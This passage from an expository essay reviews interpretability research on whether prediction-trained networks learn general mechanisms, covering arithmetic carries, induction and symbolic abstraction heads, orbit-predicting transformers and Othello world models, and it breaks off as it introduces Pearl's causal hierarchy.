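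In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1, and a small error in estimating the potential would not change it. In other sums, a tiny error would. In 4,999 + 5,000, the potential for the thousands column is 0.999 and nothing is carried. In 4,999 + 5,001 it is exactly 1, and the answer changes from 9,999 to 10,000. If the model's estimate of this quantity is slightly noisy, as Wen and colleagues propose, most sums will still come out right, but those with a potential near a whole number will often be wrong by one. Wen and colleagues observed this pattern. It also fits the larger models' errors on close calls, although nobody has shown that those models work in the same way.

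Simple probes could often read the correct digit from Qwen3-4B's activations even when the model wrote the wrong one. Wen and colleagues used this to build a check that compares two decoded quantities, the column total and the carry potential, and corrects many of the mistakes. So some of the errors arise when the model turns a good internal estimate into an exact digit. One of the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also produces an estimate of size that is usually close enough.

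A transformer can learn ordinary addition with carrying through gradient descent when it is trained on addition. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained that network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger network used the inserted addition circuits for subtraction as well. This supports the transfer premise only modestly, because subtraction is closely related to addition and the researchers inserted the circuits themselves.

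*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) comes closest to separating what a language model could compute from what training leads it to compute. It studies two small models that read numbers digit by digit, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Their accuracy on addition falls as the numbers get longer, to at most 2% at every length from 17 digits upwards for the larger model and from 9 digits upwards for the smaller one. An AI agent then wrote an adding mechanism directly into the models' weights. The agent could practise only on numbers of up to 12 digits, yet in all ten sessions the resulting model made no mistakes on a test with 100 problems at each length up to 30 digits.

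The capacity premise therefore holds for exact addition of 30-digit numbers, even in a model with half a billion weights. The search premise fails for the same task, since training on text had not produced the mechanism. Fine-tuning the model on the agent's practice material, with a common method that trains a small set of added weights, did not produce it either, and accuracy again fell as the numbers grew. This tested only one fine-tuning method on small models, and a different training procedure might have found an exact adder.

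## Inferring an abstract rule from examples

Someone who reads "cat dog cat" and then "sun tree" can guess that the next word is "sun", because the third word in the example repeats the first. If the example had been "cat dog dog", the next word would be "tree". Researchers write these rules as ABA and ABB, where A and B are roles that any word can fill. A network can memorize the answers to many small sums, but memorized answers are of little use here because the words differ every time. The network has to work out how the example words are related and apply that relation to new ones.

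### Why copying is not enough

Language models also have a simpler way of using patterns in their input. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studies attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely the next time "Harry" appears. In small models, it relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies some information about each token into the next position. The position of "Potter" therefore contains information about "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, the induction head uses that information to find the position and copies the token there.

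Large models are harder to trace, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head has to attend to the token that followed the current token last time and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. In this limited sense, even an induction head applies a rule that holds whatever the tokens are.

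Different training runs also converge on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training. In language models of every size with more than one layer, the heads formed early and abruptly, coinciding with a bump in the training loss. During the same period, the models acquired most of their in-context learning, measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Changes to the network design that shifted when the heads formed also shifted this improvement. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but in large models the evidence linking the two was mostly correlational.

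*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from somewhat larger models. When the researchers disabled all induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so it apparently had some other way of using the context.

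Gradient descent also seems to learn this mechanism in a fairly simple way. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that when a simplified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights move within only 19 dimensions. In experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the formation of the induction head. The training time needed for it to form grew with the square of the context length.

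But copying doesn't solve the ABA task. In "cat dog cat, sun tree", the next word should be "sun", but "tree" has not appeared before, so an induction head has nothing to match. Putting a separator after each word doesn't help, because in the prompts researchers use, the same separator has already come before "dog", "cat" and "tree", but never before "sun". Olsson and colleagues suggested that some induction heads match tokens that are similar rather than identical. Even if such a head matched "tree" with "dog" because both come second, it would copy "cat". The network has to recognize that "cat" repeats the first word of its sequence, and then find the first word of the new sequence, "sun".

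### Three stages in Llama

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looks for such a mechanism in Llama-3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights. The researchers gave the model two complete examples of a pattern and an unfinished third, all made of random tokens such as "iac", "ptest" and "ks". It completed the third correctly 95% of the time. In 1999, the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues had used patterns of this kind to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants and argue that human thought involves symbols.

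The proposed mechanism uses a general property of attention. A head compares a query at one position with keys at other positions, then moves values from the positions that match. What it uses to find a position can therefore differ from what it brings back. Yang and colleagues proposed that three groups of heads make use of this, one after another:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act on the third word of each complete example. They find the earlier word that matches it but bring back mainly that word's place in the example. For both "cat dog cat" and "pen cup pen", the result amounts to "same as the first word", which is the abstract variable A.
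- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third words of the complete examples and predict that the next word will again have the role A.
- Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the word that has the role A in the unfinished example and copy it. This turns the variable back into a word, "sun".

To test this, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same word has different roles. "Cat dog cat, sun tree" follows ABA, and "dog cat cat, tree sun" follows ABB. The example ends with "cat" in both, and the correct answer to both is "sun". They copied activations from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the copied activations encode only words, nothing should change, because the relevant words are the same. If they encode roles, the model should now complete "sun tree" by ABB and answer "tree", which is not the answer to either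 of the original prompts. They scored each intervention by how far it moved the logits towards that answer:

score = (tree − sun, after copying) − (tree − sun, before copying)

Here each word stands for its logit. If "sun" is 4 points higher than "tree" beforehand and 1 point lower afterwards, the score is 5.

Copying activations at the third word of the examples had this effect in early layers, where the symbol abstraction heads should act. Copying them at the end of the prompt had it in middle layers, where the symbolic induction heads should act. To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the rule the same and swapped the two words of the unfinished example. Copying activations between these prompts changed which word the model retrieved, and the effect came in later layers. In each of the three tests, only a small proportion of the model's heads had an effect larger than chance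 would explain.

The heads' attention patterns matched the proposal. For ABA examples, the symbol abstraction heads attended from the third word to the first, and for ABB examples, from the third to the second. For each of the three groups, Yang and colleagues also disabled heads in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and the probability of the correct answer soon fell to almost zero. When they disabled low-scoring heads instead, they had to disable nearly all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same result.

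The heads' outputs are less purely abstract than the three-stage diagram implies. Yang and colleagues compared them across prompts that shared either roles or words. The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads had a correlation of 0.56 with the pattern expected if they encode roles and 0.24 with the pattern expected if they encode words, so these heads keep some information about the particular word. The corresponding figures were 0.69 and 0.03 for the symbolic induction heads, and 0.11 and 0.35 for the retrieval heads. Still, a probe trained on the symbol abstraction heads' outputs to distinguish ABA from ABB was more than 98% accurate on prompts with entirely different tokens, as was one trained on the symbolic induction heads' outputs. Part of the activations therefore encodes the rule independently of the words. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model processes symbols exactly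 or only approximately.

The name "symbolic induction head" is also slightly misleading, because it could suggest that the head finds its place by the preceding variable, as an ordinary induction head does by the preceding word. Yang and colleagues tested longer rules such as AABA and ABCB, and found that the heads' queries and keys corresponded better to a word's position within its example. Such a head could find the third word of the previous examples without representing the sequence of variables before it. That works well when all the examples have the same layout, but it might work less well in ordinary prose, where they rarely do.

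The symbolic induction heads also differ from ordinary induction heads. Across all the heads in Llama, scores for symbolic and ordinary induction had a correlation of only 0.11. The symbolic induction heads were largely the same as the heads that other researchers had already identified as producing "function vectors", activations that represent the task a prompt demonstrates (correlation 0.86).

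### Other models and harder analogies

Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. The Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were almost always right when given ten examples, and all of them had the three groups of heads in the same order. These three families come from different companies, so the result is good evidence of convergence across runs. But the models are all transformers trained largely on text, so it provides little evidence about convergence across tasks.

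The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may appear only with a large enough model or enough training data. The amount or kind of data seems a more likely explanation than model size, since the smallest Gemma-2 model succeeded with about 2 billion weights and the largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion. But the two models also differ in design and training, so the comparison is not conclusive.

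The same analysis of Llama-3.1 70B found three stages in two harder kinds of task. In letter-string analogies, the model had to replace a letter with its successor or predecessor. For example, "i j k" becomes "i j l" and "b c d" becomes "b c e", so "w x y" should become "w x z". The model solved 99.2% of the successor problems and 82.0% of the predecessor problems. In verbal analogies, it had to infer from two pairs of words whether to give a synonym or an antonym. For example, after "rich : poor" and "fearful : brave", the correct answer for "energetic" is "idle".

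Many of the heads that mattered for the ABA and ABB rules also mattered for letter strings. For verbal analogies, the overlap was smaller, and some correlations between heads' scores were negative. Llama seems to use the same general procedure for all these tasks but partly different heads to carry it out. This supports the transfer premise less than a single shared mechanism would, because training that improves the heads used for one relation might not improve those used for others.

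### Data that favour a rule

Studying finished models can't explain why the mechanism formed, and retraining Llama on different text is hard, so researchers have trained small networks on artificial data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues did this for a simpler ability, learning labels from the context, in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). Each training sequence contained eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by another character for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. When the final character had also appeared earlier in the sequence, the network could instead copy its label from there. Chan and colleagues then tested the networks on new characters, with arbitrary labels given only in the context.

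Networks learned to use the context when the same characters tended to recur within a sequence and there were many kinds of character, each rare. It also helped if a character's label varied from one sequence to another. Natural language has similar properties. An unusual surname may be absent from thousands of documents and then appear 20 times in one, and the meaning of a word often depends on the text it is in. In most experiments, networks that were better at using the context were worse at memorising labels. Networks could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, which is roughly how word frequencies are distributed in a language.

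Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, applied this approach to the ABA task. They trained networks from scratch with the same design and size as the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers. The training data consisted only of prompts with one example and two new tokens, such as "cat dog cat sun tree", and the network had to predict the sixth token.

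Li and Webb found three symbol abstraction heads in the first layer of these networks, with the same kinds of causal effect, attention pattern and abstract representation as in Llama. Yang and colleagues had found little sign of such heads in GPT-2 Small, but this result means that the model's design and size were not what prevented them from forming. The capacity premise holds for this rule even in a small transformer, although a network with nothing else to learn can devote all its weights to it. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that two layers are enough for a model to learn and apply an abstract template.

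Li and Webb then varied the training data and measured how far each network relied on an abstract representation of roles. They averaged the activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts to get a vector e_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens to get e_B. Averaging removes most of what is specific to particular tokens. On a new ABA prompt, they changed the activation z at the third token, in every layer at once:

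z → z − e_A + e_B

They did the reverse for ABB prompts. The flip rate is the proportion of prompts on which the network then gives the answer that is correct under the opposite rule. If a network represents the role separately from the word and uses that representation, its flip rate should be near 100%.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the flip rate was near 0% for networks trained on 200 different prompts and reached 100% for those trained on 100,000. It also rose with vocabulary size. For networks trained on two million prompts, it was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. Li and Webb measured the flip rate when the networks first reached 95% accuracy, except where too few training prompts kept them from generalising at all.

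Training on more rules also raised the flip rate. With 100 tokens, the rate was 5% for networks trained only on ABA and ABB, but 95% for networks trained on ten rules, such as ABABA and ABCBA. The ten rules were all five tokens long rather than three, so the longer examples may also have contributed to the difference.

### What accuracy hides

With only 200 training prompts, the failure was easy to see because the networks memorised the prompts and got new ones wrong. By giving some tokens a fixed role during training, Li and Webb also produced networks that did well on new prompts without an abstract representation of roles. At the extreme, half the tokens appeared only as A and half only as B. The network could then identify the rule without detecting a repeated token, because an A token in third place meant ABA and a B token meant ABB.

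As the proportion of fixed-role tokens rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98% to near 0%. Every network still scored near the maximum on new prompts that kept the fixed roles. Li and Webb exposed the shortcut with an out-of-distribution test that reversed the roles, so that A tokens appeared as B and vice versa. Networks trained entirely on fixed-role tokens with a vocabulary of 100 failed this test.

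With 10,000 tokens, however, the networks passed the reversed test even when every training token had a fixed role. The shortcut predicted the training data perfectly in both cases, so the data did not rule it out. It may have become less practical because a network using it has to store the role of every token, which takes more storage for 10,000 tokens than for 100. Comparing the third token with the first two works the same way for any vocabulary. This would fit Varma and colleagues' theory that networks learn a general method when it needs less weight than memorising, although Li and Webb did not measure how much weight each method needed.

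The low flip rates in small vocabularies without fixed roles are harder to interpret. With 100 tokens and two rules, the network trained on about 1% of roughly 188 million possible prompts. It got at least 95% of new prompts right, so it can't have been relying on memorised prompts. Li and Webb describe its method as non-symbolic and based on simple statistics, but they don't report a kind of prompt on which it fails. A network that compared the words directly at the end of the prompt, without storing an abstract role at the third token, might get every prompt right and still have a flip rate of zero. The evidence that low diversity produces a shortcut is therefore much stronger for the fixed-role tokens, where a second test confirmed it.

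With longer training, the flip rate rose sharply even for vocabularies of 50 and 100, long after accuracy had levelled off. The delay resembles grokking, except that these networks already did well on new prompts before the rise. Li and Webb used no weight decay, so an explicit penalty on large weights cannot have caused the rise. They did use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and, like weight decay, discourages overfitting.

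On the 50-token task, Li and Webb compared their usual network, which had 86 million weights, with a two-layer network that had about half a million. The larger network reached 95% accuracy much sooner, but its flip rate was still 0% then and took about 6.5 times as long to rise. Unexpectedly, the smaller network, which learned more slowly, already had a flip rate of 96% when it reached the same accuracy. Li and Webb think the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical method. If they are right, extra capacity can make it easier for gradient descent to find another method before the abstract rule.

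### Networks without attention

Attention seems well suited to this task, since it compares tokens and can use one kind of information to retrieve another. Li and Webb tested whether these properties explained why the networks learned the rule. They trained three altered transformers with a vocabulary of 10,000. One had separate feed-forward weights for each position, another used the same projection for queries, keys and values, and the third replaced the usual query-key comparison with a small learned network. The first two alterations left the flip rate at 100%, and the third lowered it to about 90% on average.

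They also trained multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of feed-forward layers, without attention, and receive the whole prompt at once. These had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, and took about 40,000 training steps to reach maximum accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. As with the transformer, fixed-role tokens lowered their flip rate, and a larger vocabulary allowed them to pass the reversed test. Two very different designs respond similarly to changes in the data, which is stronger evidence of convergence than the similarity between Llama and Gemma.

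An earlier paper, *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023), proves a limit on how general the perceptrons' solution can be. On a related task with abstract templates, a multilayer perceptron trained by standard methods will not generalise reliably to symbols absent from its training data. Suitable weights for the perceptron exist, so the capacity premise holds, but the search premise fails because training gives the network no way to tell one unseen symbol from another. The paper also proves a positive result for transformers.

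This is compatible with Li and Webb's results because the theorem concerns words a network has never encountered, and their test prompts generally used new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary. Their perceptrons learned a rule that works across thousands of known words. Chan and colleagues also found that design mattered. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, failed to learn labels from the context when trained on the same data as transformers that succeeded. Li and Webb's conclusion that diversity matters and design doesn't may therefore hold only for tasks like theirs.

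Li and Webb did find a similar pattern in one other task. The prompts used arbitrary tokens but had the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the network has to link each name to its attribute and answer "tall". They swapped the activations that encode whether the query refers to the first pair or the second, and counted how often the network gave the other attribute. This happened 100% of the time for both transformers and perceptrons, but only 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens, and 44% when every token was always a name or always an attribute.

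### How far the convergence goes

The small transformers share only the first of Llama's three stages. They use symbol abstraction heads to infer the rule, but Li and Webb found no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads applying it. Instead, at the end of the prompt, the network stores the two new words by role in separate subspaces, or sets of directions in its activations. The following layers rotate these subspaces according to the rule, which moves the correct word to where the output layer can read it.

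Li and Webb's evidence for the rotation comes mainly from probes. They trained a probe on ABA prompts to identify which of two new words was the answer, using the same two words throughout, in either order. On ABB prompts, the probe always chose the word in role A when applied to the first five layers, and always chose the correct answer from the eighth layer onwards. So the activations change from encoding roles to encoding the answer, but the probe results are weaker evidence of how this happens than an intervention would be.

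The small networks may differ from Llama partly because their task was easier. They received a single example in a fixed format, so they never had to combine evidence from several examples, which seems to be a large part of what Llama's symbolic induction heads do. Li and Webb suspect that a wider range of rules, and more uncertainty about which one applies, would produce the missing heads, but they have not tested this. We also don't know how the perceptrons carry out the task. A high flip rate shows that they have a usable representation of the rule, but many different computations could produce or use one.

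These results may not carry over directly to language models, because every prompt in Li and Webb's training data depended on the rule, while much web text does not. Web text is still diverse in the relevant sense, since almost any name can be the buyer or the seller in a contract, and programmers can give a variable nearly any name. That diversity may be why Llama and Gemma have symbol abstraction heads, but those models also differ from GPT-2 in many other ways. A direct test would train language models on equal amounts of text that differed in how freely names and other words changed roles, then look for the heads in each model.

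## Orbits, Othello and causal models: whether a predictor recovers the process behind its data

In the ABA task, there was little to learn besides the rule. Most data come from a process with more parts, and a network might predict the data well after learning only some of them. For example, Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let him predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which could also be used to work out things that the ellipses alone could not show, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet.

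Researchers ask whether networks also make the step from Kepler to Newton. They use the term "world model" for a representation of the process that generated the data, including its current state. For a solar system, the state is the positions, velocities and masses of its sun and planets.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated solar systems. Each sequence listed the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at intervals of either a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the network learned by next-token prediction, as a language model does. The training data contained 20 billion tokens from ten million solar systems.

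On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the proportion of variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. For predictions one step ahead, the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from simply repeating each planet's last position.

Newton's law gives the force between the sun and a planet as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

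where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network predicted orbits by computing this force, it should need few examples to learn to report it. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network, which means that they continued its training on a new task. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. A very simple method did well on the same task when they gave it the true state. It took the two known points with the most similar states and based its prediction on the forces there.

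They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. When they applied symbolic regression to the simple method's predictions, it produced Newton's law every time.

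The five formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also say the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the evidence that it had five laws of its own is weak. All five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, tested on different points, and the program would also find a different formula in each sample if the predictions were merely disorderly.

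The orbits also contain little information about the planet's mass, which is part of Newton's law. A light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same path around a much heavier sun, so representing the planet's mass would hardly have improved the network's predictions. To allow for this, the researchers rescaled the forces in the first test so that the planet's mass made no difference, and in the second they included two correct force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. This transformer did no better, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

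### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not read anything off the network's activations. It examines how the network generalises from a small number of examples, which depends on its inductive bias. The test has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a possible world model and work out the state for each input sequence.
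2. They invent a task whose answers depend only on the state, and prepare 100 examples. For orbits, the answer is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state, with random weights. For a board game, they toss a coin for each board to decide whether its answer is 0 or 1.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on the 100 examples and record its answers to a separate set of inputs.
4. They repeat this for 100 invented tasks, starting from the original network each time.
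5. They take pairs of inputs and check how similar the network's answers to them are across all the tasks.

If the network generalises according to the state, two inputs with the same state should receive the same answer in every task, even if the sequences look different. Two inputs with different states should often receive different answers. For board games and other processes with a definite set of states, two scores measure this:

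R-IB = probability of the same answer, given the same state

D-IB = 1 − probability of the same answer, given different states

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 0 means an uninformative network and 1 a perfect one. Both measures are needed, because a network that always output 0 would score perfectly on R-IB while ignoring its input. States of a solar system vary continuously, so for orbits they instead measure how close the two answers are, and compare this with the answers of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

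The orbit network did badly on this test. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller test on three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, they gave a model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. They told the model that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin, but called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor.

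These models can presumably state Newton's law, since it appears in many textbooks. The masses don't change within a solar system, so each answer was a constant divided by the squared distance, and one example would have been enough to find the constant. The models may have failed to recognise the numbers as forces, or they may have recognised them and then made mistakes in hundreds of calculations. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It was also small, and all three models are now more than a year old.

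### Two positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit network's failure to how it received its data, and they changed three things about the training.

The first was the 7,000 bins. The tokens for neighbouring bins start out unrelated, so the network has to learn from the orbits that they are close together in space. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released, using a linear probe to predict each bin's coordinate from its token's representation, and got an R² of only about 0.86. When they used the probe to plot a circular orbit as the network represents it, the circle appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly would have trouble computing distances, let alone forces, although it might have stored the positions in a form that a linear probe can't read.

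In smaller experiments on points along a wave, the map improved with more data and got worse with more bins. Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good, according to the formula Liu and colleagues fitted to these results. Using fewer bins therefore helps the map but makes the predictions coarser. The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins.

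That causes a different problem. To predict a long stretch of an orbit, the network has to use its own predictions as input, and small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Liu's team therefore made a second change, adding random noise to the positions in the network's training inputs so that it learned to cope with imperfect input. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every size of training set. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu's team found the same for large training sets when they left out the noise.

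These changes improved prediction, but the force was still not precisely readable from the network. The third change was to shorten the context, the number of past positions that the network can use. If the time between positions is short, Newton's laws imply that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends the path towards the sun, and its acceleration is the gravitational force divided by the planet's mass. A network that receives only two positions can work out the straight line from them, but it has to compute the bend from what it has learned about gravity. If it receives a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

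Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to look for both the force and the parameters of the ellipse, which were its long and short axes and a vector describing its direction and elongation. With a context of two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse parameters with an R² of about 0.9. With a context of 100 positions, they recovered the ellipse parameters with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. At intermediate lengths, the network gradually became more Keplerian as the context grew.

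The network with the long context also predicted better. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Lower loss therefore favoured Kepler's description over Newton's, and the researchers obtained Newton's only by withholding information that would have helped the network predict. This is a difficulty for the argument that better prediction leads towards the underlying process. However, the ellipse has this advantage only when the input is imperfect, because two exact positions would determine the rest of the orbit in these simulations.

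Liu and colleagues regard the ellipse as the inferior result. They describe it as fitting a curve to past data, "effectively memorizing the training distribution", and speculate that a network needs the mechanism to handle situations radically unlike those in training. But "memorizing" seems too harsh, because the network could fit ellipses to new orbits, which means applying a general rule to the relations between positions. The rule also reflects the physics, since planets stay on ellipses with the sun at one focus because gravity weakens with the square of the distance.

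Fitting ellipses is still less general than applying Newton's law. A planet that passes close to a second star no longer follows an ellipse, so the fitted curve would predict its path poorly, whereas Newton's law still applies if the second star's pull is added. But the network with the two-position context might fail here too. In Liu's simulations, the sun always has the same mass and position, so the network only had to learn how much a planet's path bends at each position, not how the force depends on mass or how to combine two forces. Its representation is closer to Newton's law than an ellipse is, but it may still be much less general than the law.

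Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They simplified the original task by using one time interval instead of two. A probe can detect the force in the network's activations, but researchers have to know what to look for to train one, and the network does not output Newton's equation. The team also did not alter the network's internal representation of the force to see whether the predicted position moved, or repeat the fine-tuning test that the original network had failed.

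### The board inside an Othello network

Researchers have done causal interventions of this kind on networks that predict moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of the squares played doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

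In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on such lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. In their main data set, a program chose each move at random from the legal ones. The network therefore minimises its loss by spreading probability evenly over the legal moves, and knowing good strategy doesn't help. In tests reported in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the released network's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the network also predicted legal moves on unfamiliar branches of the game, so it had not simply memorised games.

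Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the network's activations. A nonlinear probe classified each square as black, white or empty with 88–98% accuracy, depending on the layer and set-up, compared with 76–79% for a linear probe. They also changed the activations so that the probe's output would show a different board, for example with one disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on that board.

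The difference between the two probes left some doubt, because a nonlinear probe can do some of the computation itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe works well if it classifies discs as "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) or "yours" instead of black or white. This makes sense, because in these terms the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. Changing the activations along the directions the linear probe found also changed the predicted moves.

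*How High Is 0.6?* reports that the linear probe was right about 74.5% of the time with black-and-white labels and 98.6% with mine-and-yours labels. It also calculates how accurate a probe could be if the network represented where the discs were but none of their changes of colour. The mine-and-yours figure was far above this level, but the black-and-white figure was below it and so, on its own, gave no evidence that the network tracked the flips.

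Some evidence also suggests that separately trained models converge. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello, including GPT-2, T5 and Llama-2, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. But a network can represent the board without using it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the board from inside both a one-layer and a four-layer network, but editing that representation changed the predicted moves as it should have only in the four-layer one.

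### Different boards with the same moves

Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about Othello. They trained transformers and four other kinds of network on the game, and at least 99.2% of each network's top predictions were legal moves. They then fine-tuned a trained network to write out the board. The boards it produced were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board.

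This conflicts less with the earlier findings than it may seem. If a probe is right about each square 98.6% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only about 41% of the time. A network can therefore represent most squares well and still produce many boards with a mistake. More interestingly, the mistakes tended to be ones that don't matter for the next move.

A simpler task that Vafa and colleagues used makes the reason clear. A walker moves along a line with five positions, starting at position 1. At each step it goes left, goes right or stays where it is, and the tokens record only these moves. The walker can't go left from position 1 or right from position 5. From positions 2, 3 and 4, all three moves are possible and equally likely:

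| Position | Possible next moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right |
| 2, 3 or 4 | left, stay, right |
| 5 | left, stay |

To predict the next token perfectly, a network only has to know whether the walker is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It doesn't have to distinguish the three middle states of the five-state process. Knowing that the walker is at 3 rather than 2, for example, would not reduce the loss on the next token.

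But the difference between 2 and 3 can matter later. After two steps to the right, a walker who started at 3 is at the end of the line, while one who started at 2 can still move right. So the network needs the exact position eventually, but not necessarily at every step. A transformer can recalculate the position from all the earlier moves when it needs it. A recurrent network carries forward only a summary of those moves, so if the summary were the same for 2 and 3, the network could not recover the difference.

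This may explain why the transformer did worst of the five kinds of network on the line task, since the other four all carry a summary forward. The transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Vafa and colleagues also split the D-IB score by whether the different states being compared allow the same next moves. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 when they did and 0.63 when they did not. All five kinds of network showed this pattern on both tasks, so they tended to confuse different states that allow the same next moves.

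Some differences between states never affect the predictions, however far ahead one looks. In the orbit data, the mass of a light planet is practically such a difference. If two processes give every sequence the same probability, no amount of data can show which of them produced it, a problem known as underdetermination. Even Solomonoff's ideal predictor could only favour the process with the shorter program. The data premise therefore does not guarantee that a perfect predictor will represent the true process. The predictor only has to compute something that gives the same predictions, which may leave out parts of the process that people care about.

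Vafa and colleagues' experiments also provide evidence that the Othello networks learned something useful about the board. They fine-tuned networks to report which colour had more discs. A transformer first trained on Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Training on moves also helped with two other questions about where black's discs were. These results support the transfer premise, because the original training included none of these questions.

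Surprisingly, training on Othello did not improve the transformer's results on the inductive bias probe. Its R-IB score was 0.70, about the same as the 0.71 of an untrained transformer, and its D-IB score was 0.62, well below the untrained network's 0.84. The coin-toss tasks may explain part of this result. A network that represents the board square by square is likely to give similar answers for boards that differ in only one or two squares, which lowers its D-IB score. But this doesn't explain the R-IB score, which was low because the network sometimes gave different answers when two orders of moves led to the same board.

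### Counterfactual questions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that networks trained to predict can learn only associations. He distinguishes three levels of causal question. Suppose that Y = 2X + U, where U is everything else that affects Y and averages zero. The first level, association, is about how X and Y vary together. The second, intervention, is about what happens to Y if someone sets X to 2. In this example, Y will be 4 on average.

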